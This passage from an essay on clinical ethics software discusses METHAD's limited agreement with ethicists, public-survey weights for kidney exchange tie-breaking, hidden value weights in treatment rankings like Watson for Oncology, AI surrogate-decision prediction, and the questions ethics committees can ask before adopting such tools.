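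Doctors may also ignore a human ethicist. Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist gives reasons, which a doctor feels some pressure to answer, and the ethicist can then respond. The ethicist can also ask about details that no form includes. A program has only what the clinician typed in, so a clinician who knows more about the patient has good reason to discount its advice.

Advice that staff are free to ignore should not be dismissed too quickly. Suppose a team thinks a committee is equally likely to advise either of two courses, and a program matches committees three times out of four, whichever course they advise. The program's answer then moves the odds from even to three to one in favor of the course it predicts. That would be useful at night, when no ethicist is available. But METHAD agreed with ethicists in only 60% of its test cases about futile treatment, so in a hard case the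 odds might barely move. Even a reliable prediction of the committee's verdict would leave staff without reasons to give the family.

A hospital could also let staff overrule the program but ask an ethicist to review every disagreement. If the team and the program disagree about 10 of 40 cases in a year, the ethicist reviews 10 instead of 40. But the team and the program may share a bias. If both are biased towards treatment, both could recommend treating a competent patient against his will, and nobody would review the case. The ethicist should therefore also review a random sample of the cases in which the two agree, and every case in which someone proposes to override a refusal.

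### Weights that people choose and defend

In principle, people could choose the weights themselves and defend them in public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried a version of this in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. Committees often set the weights for such software in an ad hoc way that outsiders can't follow. The researchers instead asked the public for weights to break the ties.

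They first asked 100 people online to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the researchers had mentioned it as an example. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, and 44 and 9 for general health. A second group then chose between pairs of invented patients who differed in these three respects. The table shows how often people chose each patient across all the comparisons that included that patient.

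| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | Healthy | 94.0% |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Healthy | 63.2% |
| 70 | One drink a month | Healthy | 56.1% |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Healthy | 23.6% |
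| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% |

Anyone can see the trade-offs in this ranking. Being young counted for more than drinking little, but a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranked above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer. In simulations, the exact weights made little difference beyond the order in which they put the patients. A policymaker would therefore mostly have to defend the order, which is much easier than defending the exact weights. The order did significantly raise or lower the chances of a transplant for patients with hard-to-match combinations of blood types.

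Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and say that real use would need the involvement of doctors, policymakers and patients. The survey recorded people's choices without their reasons. A hospital could tell a 70-year-old that the public preferred younger patients, but this would describe how the weights were set without explaining why age should count. The policymakers who adopted the weights would have to give that reason, and patients could then challenge it.

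The method also depends on having few factors. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest collecting a very large number of public judgements about simple cases and training a program to extend them to complicated ones. This might work, but the program would have weights that nobody chose, so Byrnes and Robinson's objection would apply again.

Another possibility is to automate only decisions that already have written rules. Rahimzadeh and colleagues work on software that helps committees decide who may use stored genetic data. It compares a researcher's request with a machine-readable version of the terms the donors consented to. If those terms exclude commercial research, for example, a company can learn why its request failed and appeal. The rule is itself a reason for the decision, because the donors' consent makes the research permissible. The nurses had no such rule to apply in the HIV case.

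### Value judgements in treatment rankings

Software can contain this kind of weighing even if it isn't presented as an ethics adviser. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. She worries that if the values behind a ranking are fixed and hidden, they may not be the patient's own, and doctor and patient may not realise that the ranking contains a value judgement. She argues for "value-flexible" systems, which can take account of different patients' values, and thinks they could help doctors and patients decide together.

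Suppose treatment A is expected to give a patient 14 more months of life, 5 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B to give 10 more months, 1 of them with severe side effects. A tool ranks them by

score = months of life − *w* × months of severe side effects

where *w* is how many months of life the patient would give up to avoid one month of severe side effects. With *w* = 0.5, A scores 11.5 and B scores 9.5. With *w* = 2, A scores 4 and B scores 8. If the maker sets *w* at 0.5 without telling anyone, a patient who would have chosen B sees A at the top of the list. If the tool asks her first, the doctor can explain why B ranks higher by referring to what she said, and she can change her answer.

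*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits a dispute between McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci over whether Watson threatened patients' autonomy. A busy oncologist may not ask about side effects, particularly if nothing on the screen shows that Watson's ranking depends on *w*. This weakens the reply to McDougall that a ranking only starts a conversation and that a good oncologist will ask anyway.

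Value-flexibility helps most when the trade-off concerns only the patient's own life. It is less useful in the HIV case, where the question was whether the 17-year-old's refusal should bind the staff. If he could set the weight on his own refusal, he could settle that question in his own favor.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

An unconscious patient can't set a weight or answer a question. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with respiratory failure and sepsis who has been on a ventilator for almost a week. She has brain damage, her kidneys are failing, and her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis. Software might help them by predicting what she would choose.

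Researchers can sometimes check a prediction of this kind, unlike a moral verdict. They can ask people in advance what they would want and test whether the software predicts their answers. The test is imperfect, because healthy people may judge dialysis differently from people who need it, and most patients in this woman's condition will never be able to say whether the prediction was right. Still, a family could reasonably want to know how often the software had been right about people whose wishes were known.

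An accurate prediction may still be a poor reason. Suppose the software gives a 70% chance that she would refuse dialysis, because 70% of women of her age and background do. Her children could reply that she has never much resembled other women of her age. A prediction based on her own letters or past decisions would be closer to a reason, because her children could recognise her in it or object that it is wrong about her. As with the MICAPS threshold, someone also has to make a value judgement, here about how high the probability must be before doctors withhold treatment that could keep her alive.

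### What a committee should ask

An ethics committee considering any of these tools can begin by asking whose judgements the labels record. METHAD's labels came from casebook authors and the ethicists on the team. The committee should find out whether patients or nurses had any part in the labelling, and how often the labellers disagreed. If six out of ten ethicists would have respected a refusal, a label of "respect" does not show that four disagreed.

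The committee should then ask how the weights were set, whether by a training procedure, a survey or a panel of experts. In each case, it needs the name of someone who will defend the weights when a family objects and who has the power to change them.

A third question is whether staff can state their reasons without citing the tool. They can test this by writing their note for the patient's record, deleting every sentence that mentions the software, and showing the rest to a colleague outside the team. In the HIV case, the note would still contain the reasons that staff would have to use force twice a day and that treatment would fail without the patient's cooperation. If staff had written only that the program gave forced treatment a score of 0.2, nothing would remain. They would then have to work out why the recommendation was right, or find an ethicist to help them.

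Finally, the committee should ask who may overrule the tool and how often they do. If staff had the right to overrule it but had not done so in 50 difficult cases, its advice would be close to binding in practice. The person with this authority should be available when staff have to act, including at night, and the patient or family should know how to reach them.
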